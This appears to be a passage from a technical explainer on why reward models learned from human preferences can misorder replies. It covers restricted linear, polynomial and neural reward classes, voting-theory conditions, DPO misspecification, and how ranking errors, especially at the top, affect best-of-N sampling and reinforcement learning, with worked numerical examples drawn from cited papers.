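A reward model can also get the order wrong because it is restricted to a limited class of functions. If every item has its own free score and labellers compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit never reverses a pair on which everyone agrees. This guarantee no longer holds when the class is limited, even if some function in it gives the right order. Researchers have proved this for linear functions, polynomials and small neural networks, using specially constructed item sets. In one real dataset with fixed features, a linear Bradley–Terry model reversed about 2% of the pairs on which five people agreed. No such figure seems to exist for large reward models that learn their own features.

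### Which orders a linear reward can produce

A linear reward function scores each item by multiplying its numerical features by weights and adding the results. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three items at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Position is the only feature, so there is only one weight. A positive weight gives the order 2, 1, 0, and a negative weight gives 0, 1, 2. No weight produces the other four of the six possible orders, including both that put the middle item first. The robot that should walk at medium speed has the same problem.

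Adding features helps, because a linear reward with d features can produce every order of up to d + 1 items, unless the items line up like these three. With more items, the share of possible orders it can produce falls quickly. For ten items with two features, each of the 45 pairs ties along one line of weights. These lines divide the weight directions into at most 90 sectors, each with its own order, so a linear reward can produce at most 90 of the roughly 3.6 million possible orders.

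With language models, the features can be the numbers a pretrained model computes just before its final layer. The developer replaces that layer with a linear one that outputs a score. The linear theory applies directly if training changes only the new layer.

### Two minimum conditions

The true order here is the labellers' own, and a reward model that respects it should meet two conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the model to score A above B if every labeller prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if the reward class contains one.

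Pareto optimality is the more basic condition. Every standard voting rule satisfies it in the ordinary setting, where any ranking is possible, so Halpern and colleagues treat it as a minimum requirement. Majority consistency can fail even with unrestricted scores, as in the earlier example of the 55% and the 45%. Pareto failures are therefore clearer evidence of the effect of limiting the reward class.

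Large groups rarely agree completely, so the Pareto condition rarely applies to them. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) argue in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that it matters more when the "labellers" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each pair of replies is compared separately on each principle. In that case, a Pareto failure means that the less helpful and more harmful reply gets the higher score.

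### One labeller, three items

Hollender and Kraiczy show how this can happen with a single labeller who never makes a mistake. Suppose the labeller values an item with features (x, y) at 0.5x + y. The items are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1), worth 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the labeller ranks them a, c, b. The reward model has two weights, and their squares can sum to at most 1.

The best-fitting weights are about (0.998, 0.055). They score a at 1.00, b at 0 and c at −0.09, so the model ranks c below b. The labeller's own weights, scaled down to length 1, are also allowed and give the right order, but they have a higher loss.

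| Comparison | Loss with the labeller's weights (0.447, 0.894) | Loss with the best-fitting weights (0.998, 0.055) |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| a over c | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| c over b | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Total | 1.68 | 1.34 |

b and c are so close together that the limit on the weights' length keeps their scores within 0.14 of each other. The loss on that pair therefore stays between 0.62 and 0.77, whatever the weights. The difference between a and b is seven times as long as the difference between b and c, so the loss on a and b can range from 0.31 to 1.31. Pointing the weights towards a lowers the loss on the two long comparisons by much more than it raises the loss on the short one. Among weights that rank c at least as high as b, the lowest total loss is 1.49.

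Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights' length to a budget. Long comparisons, and those that point in a common direction, have the most influence on the fitted weights. The problem goes away when the limit is above about 4.3. The best fit then ranks c above b, because a is so far ahead that widening its lead improves the fit little.

### How disagreement limits the scores

With no length limit, a single consistent labeller causes no such failure, since larger weights in the right direction always lower the loss. When labellers disagree, however, the loss on a disputed pair rises again once its scores are too far apart. This keeps the weights small even without a length limit, and the model can then misrank a pair on which everyone agrees.

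*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to prove that linear reward models can fail both conditions. The construction starts with the items a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Suppose 70% of labellers value an item (x, y) at x + y and the other 30% at −x. The two groups disagree on all three pairs, and the best-fitting weights are about (0.58, 0).

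If we now add a near-copy of each item, with the copy of c at (−0.01, 0.02), both groups value this copy at 0.01 and c at 0, so everyone prefers the copy. But the near-copies hardly change the best-fitting weights, which score the copy just below zero and therefore below c. The fit also fails majority consistency, because a majority agrees with the larger group's ranking on every pair and the linear function x + y produces that ranking.

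The reward class contains the true order here, as it did for the single labeller, but no function in the class that gives this order fits the disputed pairs as well as one that gives a wrong order. The theorem covers the log loss and most other convex losses in use, and it holds even if every labeller compares every pair. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the original proof contains an incorrect weight vector, which can be corrected without affecting the result.

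### A voting rule for linear rewards

One possible remedy is to penalise the model only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair. Ge and colleagues show that this restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. They also prove that no rule based only on which item each majority prefers can guarantee Pareto optimality if the ranking must come from a linear reward function. When no such function produces the majority's ranking, the rule has to go against the majority on at least one pair, and it treats a pair with 51% support the same as one with 100%.

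Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, uses both kinds of information. It counts how many rivals each item beats by a majority, and it considers only linear rankings that keep every pair in the order everyone agrees on. First place goes to the item with the most majority wins among those that can come first in such a ranking. The rule fills second place the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continues down the list. Each placement can be checked efficiently with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

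This rule satisfies both conditions, and if a majority of labellers rank the same item first, so does the rule. However, it assumes that a linear function could produce each labeller's ranking. If everyone prefers the middle of three items on a line, no linear ranking respects the unanimous pairs, so the rule cannot produce a ranking. It also requires the majority's choice on every pair, which ordinary preference data does not provide. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the missing information from samples. They present the rule as a theoretical contribution and do not try to outperform existing methods.

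### Polynomials and small neural networks

A more flexible reward class does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can still fail both conditions, even with two features and three labellers.

The construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 items for polynomials of degree d, which is 8 items for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Two labellers rank items by x and the third ranks them by y. The items are placed so that the third labeller disagrees with the other two on every pair except one, an item at the origin and another slightly above and to the right of it. All three labellers prefer the second item. But the scores that best fit the disputed pairs are those of the function −x − y, which is lower at the second item than at the first. There are enough other items that no other polynomial of degree d gives the same scores, so the best overall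 fit stays close to −x − y and reverses the unanimous pair.

A similar result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the features and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. For every width of two or more units, the network can fail Pareto optimality under some limit on the size of its parameters. The proof constructs an example with 27 items for a network with two units and 1,683 for one with ten.

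Both proofs first fix the size of the reward class and then choose items on which it fails. For any given set of distinct items, a large enough polynomial or network can score each item independently, which restores the guarantee that holds when scores can be set freely. The theorems therefore show that no fixed size works for every dataset, but not how often failures occur in ordinary data.

### Comparisons in every direction

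Hollender and Kraiczy also ask whether better data can fix a linear reward model. In a linear model, a comparison matters only through the difference between the two items' features, which has a direction and a length. They prove that the fitted model satisfies Pareto optimality if these differences cover all directions evenly and have equal length, and at least two labellers have different weights. The guarantee also applies to pairs that no labeller has compared.

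The proof relies on the data being distributed symmetrically in all directions. A labeller's loss then depends only on the length of the model's weights and their angle to the labeller's own weights, and a smaller angle gives a lower loss. If the model reverses a pair on which all labellers agree, some rotation of its weights reduces their angle to every labeller's weights without changing their length. This lowers every labeller's loss, so the original weights cannot have been the best fit.

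This result requires equal lengths, because Pareto optimality can fail when lengths vary with direction, even if the directions are evenly spread. A developer can rescale every difference to length 1 before computing the loss without changing the labellers' preferences. In the example with one labeller, rescaling barely restores the right order, because two of the three comparisons still point in almost the same direction.

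Covering all directions evenly is harder, since real features often number in the hundreds and a model's replies may differ mainly along a few directions. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for gaps in the coverage, then giving more weight to rare directions or collecting more comparisons there. They leave open how many comparisons this would take.

Perfectly even data does not guarantee majority consistency, but this may be acceptable. Suppose a share p of labellers have one set of weights and the rest have another. Majority consistency would require the model to jump from one set to the other as p passes 50%. The fitted model instead moves gradually between them, which many developers may prefer.

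### The smallest correction

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and ask how far the scores must depart from a linear function to satisfy both conditions. They add a separate correction to each item's linear score. A linear program then finds the weights and corrections that minimize the total correction while keeping a minimum gap between the scores in every unanimous pair and every majority pair. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops enough majority pairs to break it, but never a unanimous one.

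Suppose that everyone ranks three items with feature values 0, 1 and 2 in the order 1, 2, 0, from best to worst, and that the minimum gap between scores is 0.001. A weight of 0.0005 and a correction of 0.0015 to the middle item give scores of 0, 0.002 and 0.001, which are in the right order. The correction is tiny only because the minimum gap is tiny. With m items, the smallest total correction needed is at most about m²/4 times the minimum gap, whatever the features are, so a small total is not evidence that the linear function is nearly right.

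The corrections also apply only to items in the data. To score a new reply, a developer has to use the weights alone, which in this example puts item 2 back above item 1. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore tested a second version that adds a penalty when the weights alone do not produce the required gap.

In the data, groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. A pretrained sentence encoder converted each statement into 768 features, and for some tests, these were compressed into fewer. The table shows results for 500 topics at a time, using the weights alone.

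| Features | Method | Unanimous and majority pairs reversed | Unanimous pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | Bradley–Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% |
| 768 | Correction with penalty | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 500 | Bradley–Terry | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| 500 | Correction with penalty | 13.3% | 5.1% |
| 150 | Bradley–Terry | 25.7% | 8.3% |
| 150 | Correction with penalty | 23.5% | 9.3% |

Nasipuri and colleagues describe the result with all 768 features as a 16% reduction in violations, but the violation rate fell by 16 percentage points, from 17.5% to 1.4%, so the new method removed 92% of them. With fewer features, the advantage is much smaller, and the Bradley–Terry model reverses fewer unanimous pairs than the new method.

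The large improvement may not carry over to new statements. The researchers counted violations on the same rankings they used for fitting and reported no test on other topics. Four statements on each of 500 topics give only 1,500 independent score differences, so 768 weights can match many of the rankings without capturing a general pattern.

The set-up may also have favoured the new method. Every weight had to lie between −1 and 1. This hardly restricts a method that needs gaps of only 0.00001, but it could prevent a Bradley–Terry model from matching the answer probabilities. The Bradley–Terry optimiser ran for at most 100 steps, which may have been too few.

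Agreement among five people also does not establish that the wider population agrees. If the population is evenly split on a pair, five randomly chosen people will still all agree one time in 16. The population may therefore be divided on some of the reversed "unanimous" pairs.

### Reward models that learn their own features

Developers of large reward models often train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model with fixed features as a convenient special case. Training the features can move two similar replies further apart, which would remove the cause of the failure in the one-labeller example. The earlier test on near-synonyms suggests that large networks can do this when the training data favours it.

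However, a reward model mostly scores replies that were not in its training data. If two new replies differ in a way that was rare in the comparisons, training may have done little to separate their scores. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their negative results extend to deeper networks and to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, if the architecture is fixed and the parameters are bounded. A proof would again show only that some dataset causes a failure.

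Richer features also cannot help when the preferences have no consistent order. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One part comes from replies that the features cannot tell apart, and the other from preferences that no single score can match, even if the features distinguish every reply.

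In one example, three replies form a cycle, and each beats the next two-thirds of the time. A model with two features can distinguish all three replies, but no scores fit the cycle. With only one feature, two of the replies look identical, which removes the cycle from the model's input along with the information about how those two replies differ. In both cases, the lowest possible avoidable loss is about 0.057 per pair.

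Adding features to a reward model cannot raise its lowest possible loss, because the model can give them zero weight. Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make the fit worse, and in their experiments the avoidable loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. The higher loss they observed with more features must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting. With enough data, richer features bring the fitted order closer to the ranking by average win rate.

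They also prove that training the features and the reward function together is not guaranteed to find the best balance between the two kinds of loss. However, the proof covers a repeated process in which each round shifts the data further towards high-scoring replies, so we can conclude little from it about a single round of training on fixed data. Their experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot dialogues used features from pretrained encoders.

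A more direct test would be to train a whole network on part of a dataset in which several people judged every pair, then count how many of the remaining pairs it ranks in the opposite order to a unanimous human judgment. The rankings that Nasipuri and colleagues used would be suitable, because five people ranked every set of statements.

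## What a wrong order does to the trained model

If a system just returns the highest-scored reply, the reward model only has to put replies in the right order. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, so a reward model with a perfect order can train a system more slowly than one that ranks some replies wrongly. The harm from a wrong order depends largely on where the mistakes are. Reversing the order of the worst half of replies matters little, but putting one rare, bad reply at the top can undo the gains from training. The usual measure of a reward model, its accuracy on pairs of replies, counts both kinds of mistake equally and in most experiments has been a poor predictor of the results of reinforcement learning.

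### When the right order is enough

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves Sun and colleagues' point that best-of-N sampling only needs the reward model to rank responses in the right order.

Training can require more than scores in the right order, because such scores can still misrank policies that mix several replies, as the earlier scores of 50, 3 and −8 did. Suppose three replies have true rewards of 10, 4 and 0, and the reward model learns their square roots, 3.16, 2 and 0. A policy that gives the best and worst replies equally often has an average true reward of 5, higher than the 4 from always giving the middle reply. But its average learned score is 1.58, lower than the middle reply's 2.

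A model that cannot always give the best reply may have to choose between attempting a full solution and giving a partial answer. On a hard problem, its attempts might succeed half the time, while a partial answer is always worth 4. If training can change how often the model attempts the solution but not how often it succeeds, training on the learned scores will stop it from attempting the solution at all. If the model starts by choosing each option half the time, its average true reward then drops from 4.5 to 4.

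The size of the scores also matters when developers penalise the model for departing from its starting point, as they usually do. If nothing else limits the policy, the best one under this penalty gives reply y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting model, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β is now the weight of the penalty. With the right order, this formula always favours better replies, so the average true reward cannot fall below its starting level. How far it rises depends on the gaps. Suppose the starting model writes the three replies 1%, 50% and 49% of the time, from best to worst, for an average of 2.1. With β = 2, training on the true rewards raises the average to 5.2, and training on their square roots raises it only to 3.1. Most of this loss is a matter of scale. If the developer weakens the penalty until the model departs equally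 far from its starting point, the square roots give 5.1.

### Scores that are too close together

Reinforcement learning makes a reply more likely when it scores above the average of the model's current replies, by an amount that depends on the difference. If the reward model gives all these replies nearly the same score, the trained model hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the model's own replies. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

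They tested this by training a language model of 2.8 billion parameters with six reward models, using an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. Five were ordinary reward models, which correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the starting model's replies. The sixth ranked replies in the true order but with smaller gaps between their rewards. Its rewards had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and the true reward rose much more slowly with it than with the less accurate reward models. Early in training, some of the ordinary reward models worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, because with an inaccurate reward model the true reward levels off sooner and may start to fall.

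Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting model's replies. The second figure is weak evidence about reward models in general. Accuracy and variance fell together among the five ordinary models, so the negative correlation comes from the sixth, which the researchers built to be both accurate and slow.

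A wrong order can even speed up training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) simulated a model choosing among replies worth 1, 0.8 and −1. When the 0.8 reply started out much more likely than the best one, the model first learned to give it nearly every time, then almost stopped improving. When the researchers scored that reply −1 instead, the model learned the best reply without this delay. The proof covers a simple model with a single prompt, but the same problem can arise when developers reward partial success. The researchers also trained a language model to satisfy two constraints at once, one of them much easier at the start. When each constraint earned half a point, the model could end up learning only the easy one, whereas rewarding only complete success could teach it both.

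### Direct preference optimization

In DPO, developers fit the language model to the comparisons directly. They rearrange the formula for the best penalised policy to give the reward that would make a given policy optimal:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z.

The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. Inserting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

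P(A over B) = σ(β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B))).

Developers then adjust the language model until this formula makes the labellers' answers as probable as possible. The quantity β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), called the implicit reward, rises when training makes a reply more likely. The policies the language model can express (the policy class) therefore also determine which rewards it can express (the reward class).

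If the language model could express every policy, DPO and two-stage training (a reward model followed by reinforcement learning) would give the same result. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse the case where it cannot. They assume unlimited data, perfect optimisation and labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and they judge each policy by its true reward minus the penalty.

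| Reward class | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the true reward | Contains the best policy | Both methods find the best policy |
| Contains the true reward | Too small | Two-stage training is at least as good and sometimes better |
| Too small | Contains the best policy | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better |
| Too small | Too small | Either can be better, but they tie if both classes express the same rewards |

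In the second row, two-stage training learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the model can express. DPO instead picks the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons, which may be a different policy. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the model's current replies, does not always close this gap. In the last row, it can beat both methods, even when those two tie.

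Shi and colleagues argue that the policy class is more likely to be too small than a reward class of the same size. A reward model scores a finished reply, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its choice of each token has to reflect the value of everything that could follow.

This can also make DPO need more data. In an example where the reward depends on only k of d features, the error in the learned reward after n comparisons is at most about √(k ln d / n) for a reward model and at least about d/n for DPO. These bounds show an advantage for the reward model only when n is below roughly d²/(k ln d). With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, that is about 14,500 comparisons, ignoring constants.

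In experiments with a language model of 774 million parameters, two-stage training did better than online DPO when half of the language model's layers were frozen, and did worse when most of the reward model's layers were frozen. These results fit the theory, but in tests that needed an adequate reward class, the researchers used the true reward itself, so two-stage training had no reward-learning error, an advantage no developer would have.

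### How DPO can reverse a preference

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the implicit reward closest to the true one, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pukdee and colleagues' result for ordinary reward models has the same form. If the policy class is too small, the mix of comparisons can therefore determine the learned order, even with unlimited data from labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

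In Gopalan and colleagues' example, replies A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the starting model gives each one a third of the time. Training can change only one number, θ, and the replies' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Making A more likely therefore makes B less likely. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0.

If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets βθ close to 1, which correctly puts A one point above C but also puts A above B. With β = 1, the probability of A rises from 33% to 67%, and that of B, the best reply, falls to 9%. The average true reward drops from 2 to 1.85. Two-stage training would learn all three rewards correctly and use θ to make B more likely, raising the average to 2.42. If all pairs are equally common, DPO also makes B more likely, and the average is 2.17. DPO puts A above B only when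 comparisons of A with C are more than about 3.6 times as common as comparisons of each of the other two pairs.

Their correction, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable extra score to every reply in the training data. The extra scores help to fit the comparisons, but they must not change the policy if used as rewards, at least for small changes. In the example, A and B must therefore have the same extra score. Setting βθ to −0.5 and giving A and B an extra 1.5 each produces scores of 1, 2 and 0, which have the same gaps as the true rewards. The fit is then perfect for every pair, so B becomes more likely whatever the mix of comparisons. With β = 1, the average true reward is 2.20, below the 2.42 from two-stage training, because the correction is accurate only when the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

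### Preference-tuned models that rank the worse reply higher

Earlier work found evidence that preference training often leaves a model's ranking of replies unchanged. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often a language model gives the preferred reply in a pair a higher probability than the other. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested did so in under 60% of pairs on common datasets. On one dataset, four well-known models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length.

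For comparison, they derived how a model would rank the replies after perfect training. If a share a of people prefer the better reply, the ideal ratio of its probability to that of the worse one is the starting model's ratio times

(a/(1 − a))^(1/β).

If β is 0.1 and 60% of people prefer the better reply, this factor is 58. Even an ideal model would then rank the pair incorrectly if the starting model were 100 times as likely to write the worse reply. If 70% preferred the better reply, the factor would be about 4,800, which is enough to correct the order. For the four models, the median ideal accuracy over a range of β values was 93% to 99%, or 73% to 98% with the length adjustment. Their actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below the ideal.

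Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the starting model's errors and to the DPO loss. If the starting model is e^c times as likely to write the worse reply, DPO corrects the order only once the loss on that pair falls to −ln σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 20, a plausible figure for long replies, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the order changes. When the researchers trained their own models, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the loss on new data was lowest.

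A low ranking accuracy does not mean that training failed. A longer reply is usually less probable because it contains more tokens, even if it is better. DPO's implicit reward, which measures how much training changed each reply's probability, can rank replies correctly even when their probabilities are in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training in their experiments, it rose along with the share of replies that an automated judge preferred, but later it kept rising while that share fell.

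Gopalan and colleagues later made a similar measurement on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the starting model, so the figures are not directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' 60%.

| Model | DPO, same benchmark | AuxDPO, same benchmark | DPO, other data | AuxDPO, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | +56.0 | +66.7 | +14.3 | +32.4 |
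| Llama 3.2, 1B | +77.2 | +86.4 | +14.1 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | +55.1 | +65.3 | −8.2 | +18.4 |

DPO changed the order considerably when the researchers trained and tested on different parts of the same benchmark. When they trained on UltraFeedback instead, the improvement was much smaller, and one model became less accurate than it was before training. The comparison did not include two-stage training.

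### Whether pairwise accuracy predicts the result

Benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model selects replies in best-of-N sampling. On most questions in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model has to pick the one correct reply out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the replies each model selected from 16 candidates.

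The benchmark score was a much rougher guide to results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 of the reward models. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but those that scored anywhere from 50 to 69 on the benchmark produced similarly good systems. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different base model than the one being trained, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark.

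Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 and in some cases negative. They then stopped counting a misranked pair as an error if the worse reply scored below the average for the language model's own replies, since training usually makes such a reply less likely anyway. This typically improved the correlation, but it remained below 0.4.

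Some correlations are low partly because the reward models being compared are similarly accurate. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between the accuracy of language models that act as judges and the quality of the systems trained with them. On one benchmark, however, every judge scored between 73% and 76%, so accuracy varied too little to predict much. On that benchmark, a score that included a check of the judges' reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained systems' results.

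In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give the most direct evidence of a reversal. They trained language models to write stories, using judges that either gave only a verdict or reasoned first. At every size tested, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the same reference judge gave higher ratings to the writers trained with verdict-only judges. When the judge and the writer both had four billion parameters, the writer's rating peaked at 961 with the verdict-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge.

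One explanation is that the test used stories written by people, while the judges compared stories by a model that kept changing. Another is that the reference judge favoured writers trained by judges like itself. Like the verdict-only judges, it gave no reasoning, and the researchers had trained it with the same method, so it may have made similar mistakes. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

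### Why mistakes at the top matter most

Training shifts the model towards the replies with the highest scores, so it magnifies any scoring mistakes among them. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate the effect for a starting model whose replies have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model gives the same range of scores but may assign them to the wrong replies. With β = 0.1, the top-scored tenth of replies makes up 63% of what the trained model writes.

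The formula gives the average true rewards below. The starting average is 0.50, and the model moves further from its starting point when β is smaller.

| β | Right order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Both wrong orders rank exactly 75% of random pairs correctly. Reversing the worst half causes a loss that soon disappears, but reversing the best half makes the average rise at first and then fall almost back to where it started.

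A single rare reply that the reward model overrates can do even more damage. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the starting model writes two ordinary replies 49% of the time each and a third reply 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It correctly ranks 92% of the pairs of different replies that the starting model produces. With best-of-4 sampling, the average true value rises from 0.74 to 0.84. With best-of-100, it falls to 0.47, because the rare reply is usually among the candidates and is selected for its high score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example with five outputs, where the average true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10.

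This seems to conflict with Shang and colleagues' theory, in which errors on very unlikely replies are harmless. But their guarantee is for a fixed amount of training, and the longer the training, the less likely a reply must be at the start for errors on it to be harmless.

Pairwise accuracy also reveals little about when the decline will begin. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers right and wrong answers whose scores follow two normal distributions. Right answers have the higher mean, m₁ compared with m₂, but wrong answers have the larger spread, s₂ compared with s₁. The best-scored wrong answer catches up with the best-scored right one when the number of samples is roughly

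exp((m₁ − m₂)² / (2(s₂ − s₁)²)).

Suppose the means differ by 1 and s₁ is 1. If s₂ is 1.3, the reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one 73% of the time, and the turning point is at about 260 samples. If s₂ is 1.5, the accuracy drops only to 71%, but the turning point drops to about 7 samples.

Ranking the best replies correctly is difficult because the starting model rarely writes excellent ones, so ordinary comparisons contain few of them. Developers can collect new human labels as the model improves, but this is slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues instead had a language model write a checklist for each prompt and refine it using differences between strong replies from other models. After training on general prompts, their system won 33.5% of comparisons against a stronger model when the checklists came from one pair of good replies, 36.8% with one pair of excellent replies,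 and 39.7% with four varied pairs of excellent replies. The same language model wrote the checklists and judged these comparisons, so the improvement may partly reflect its biases.
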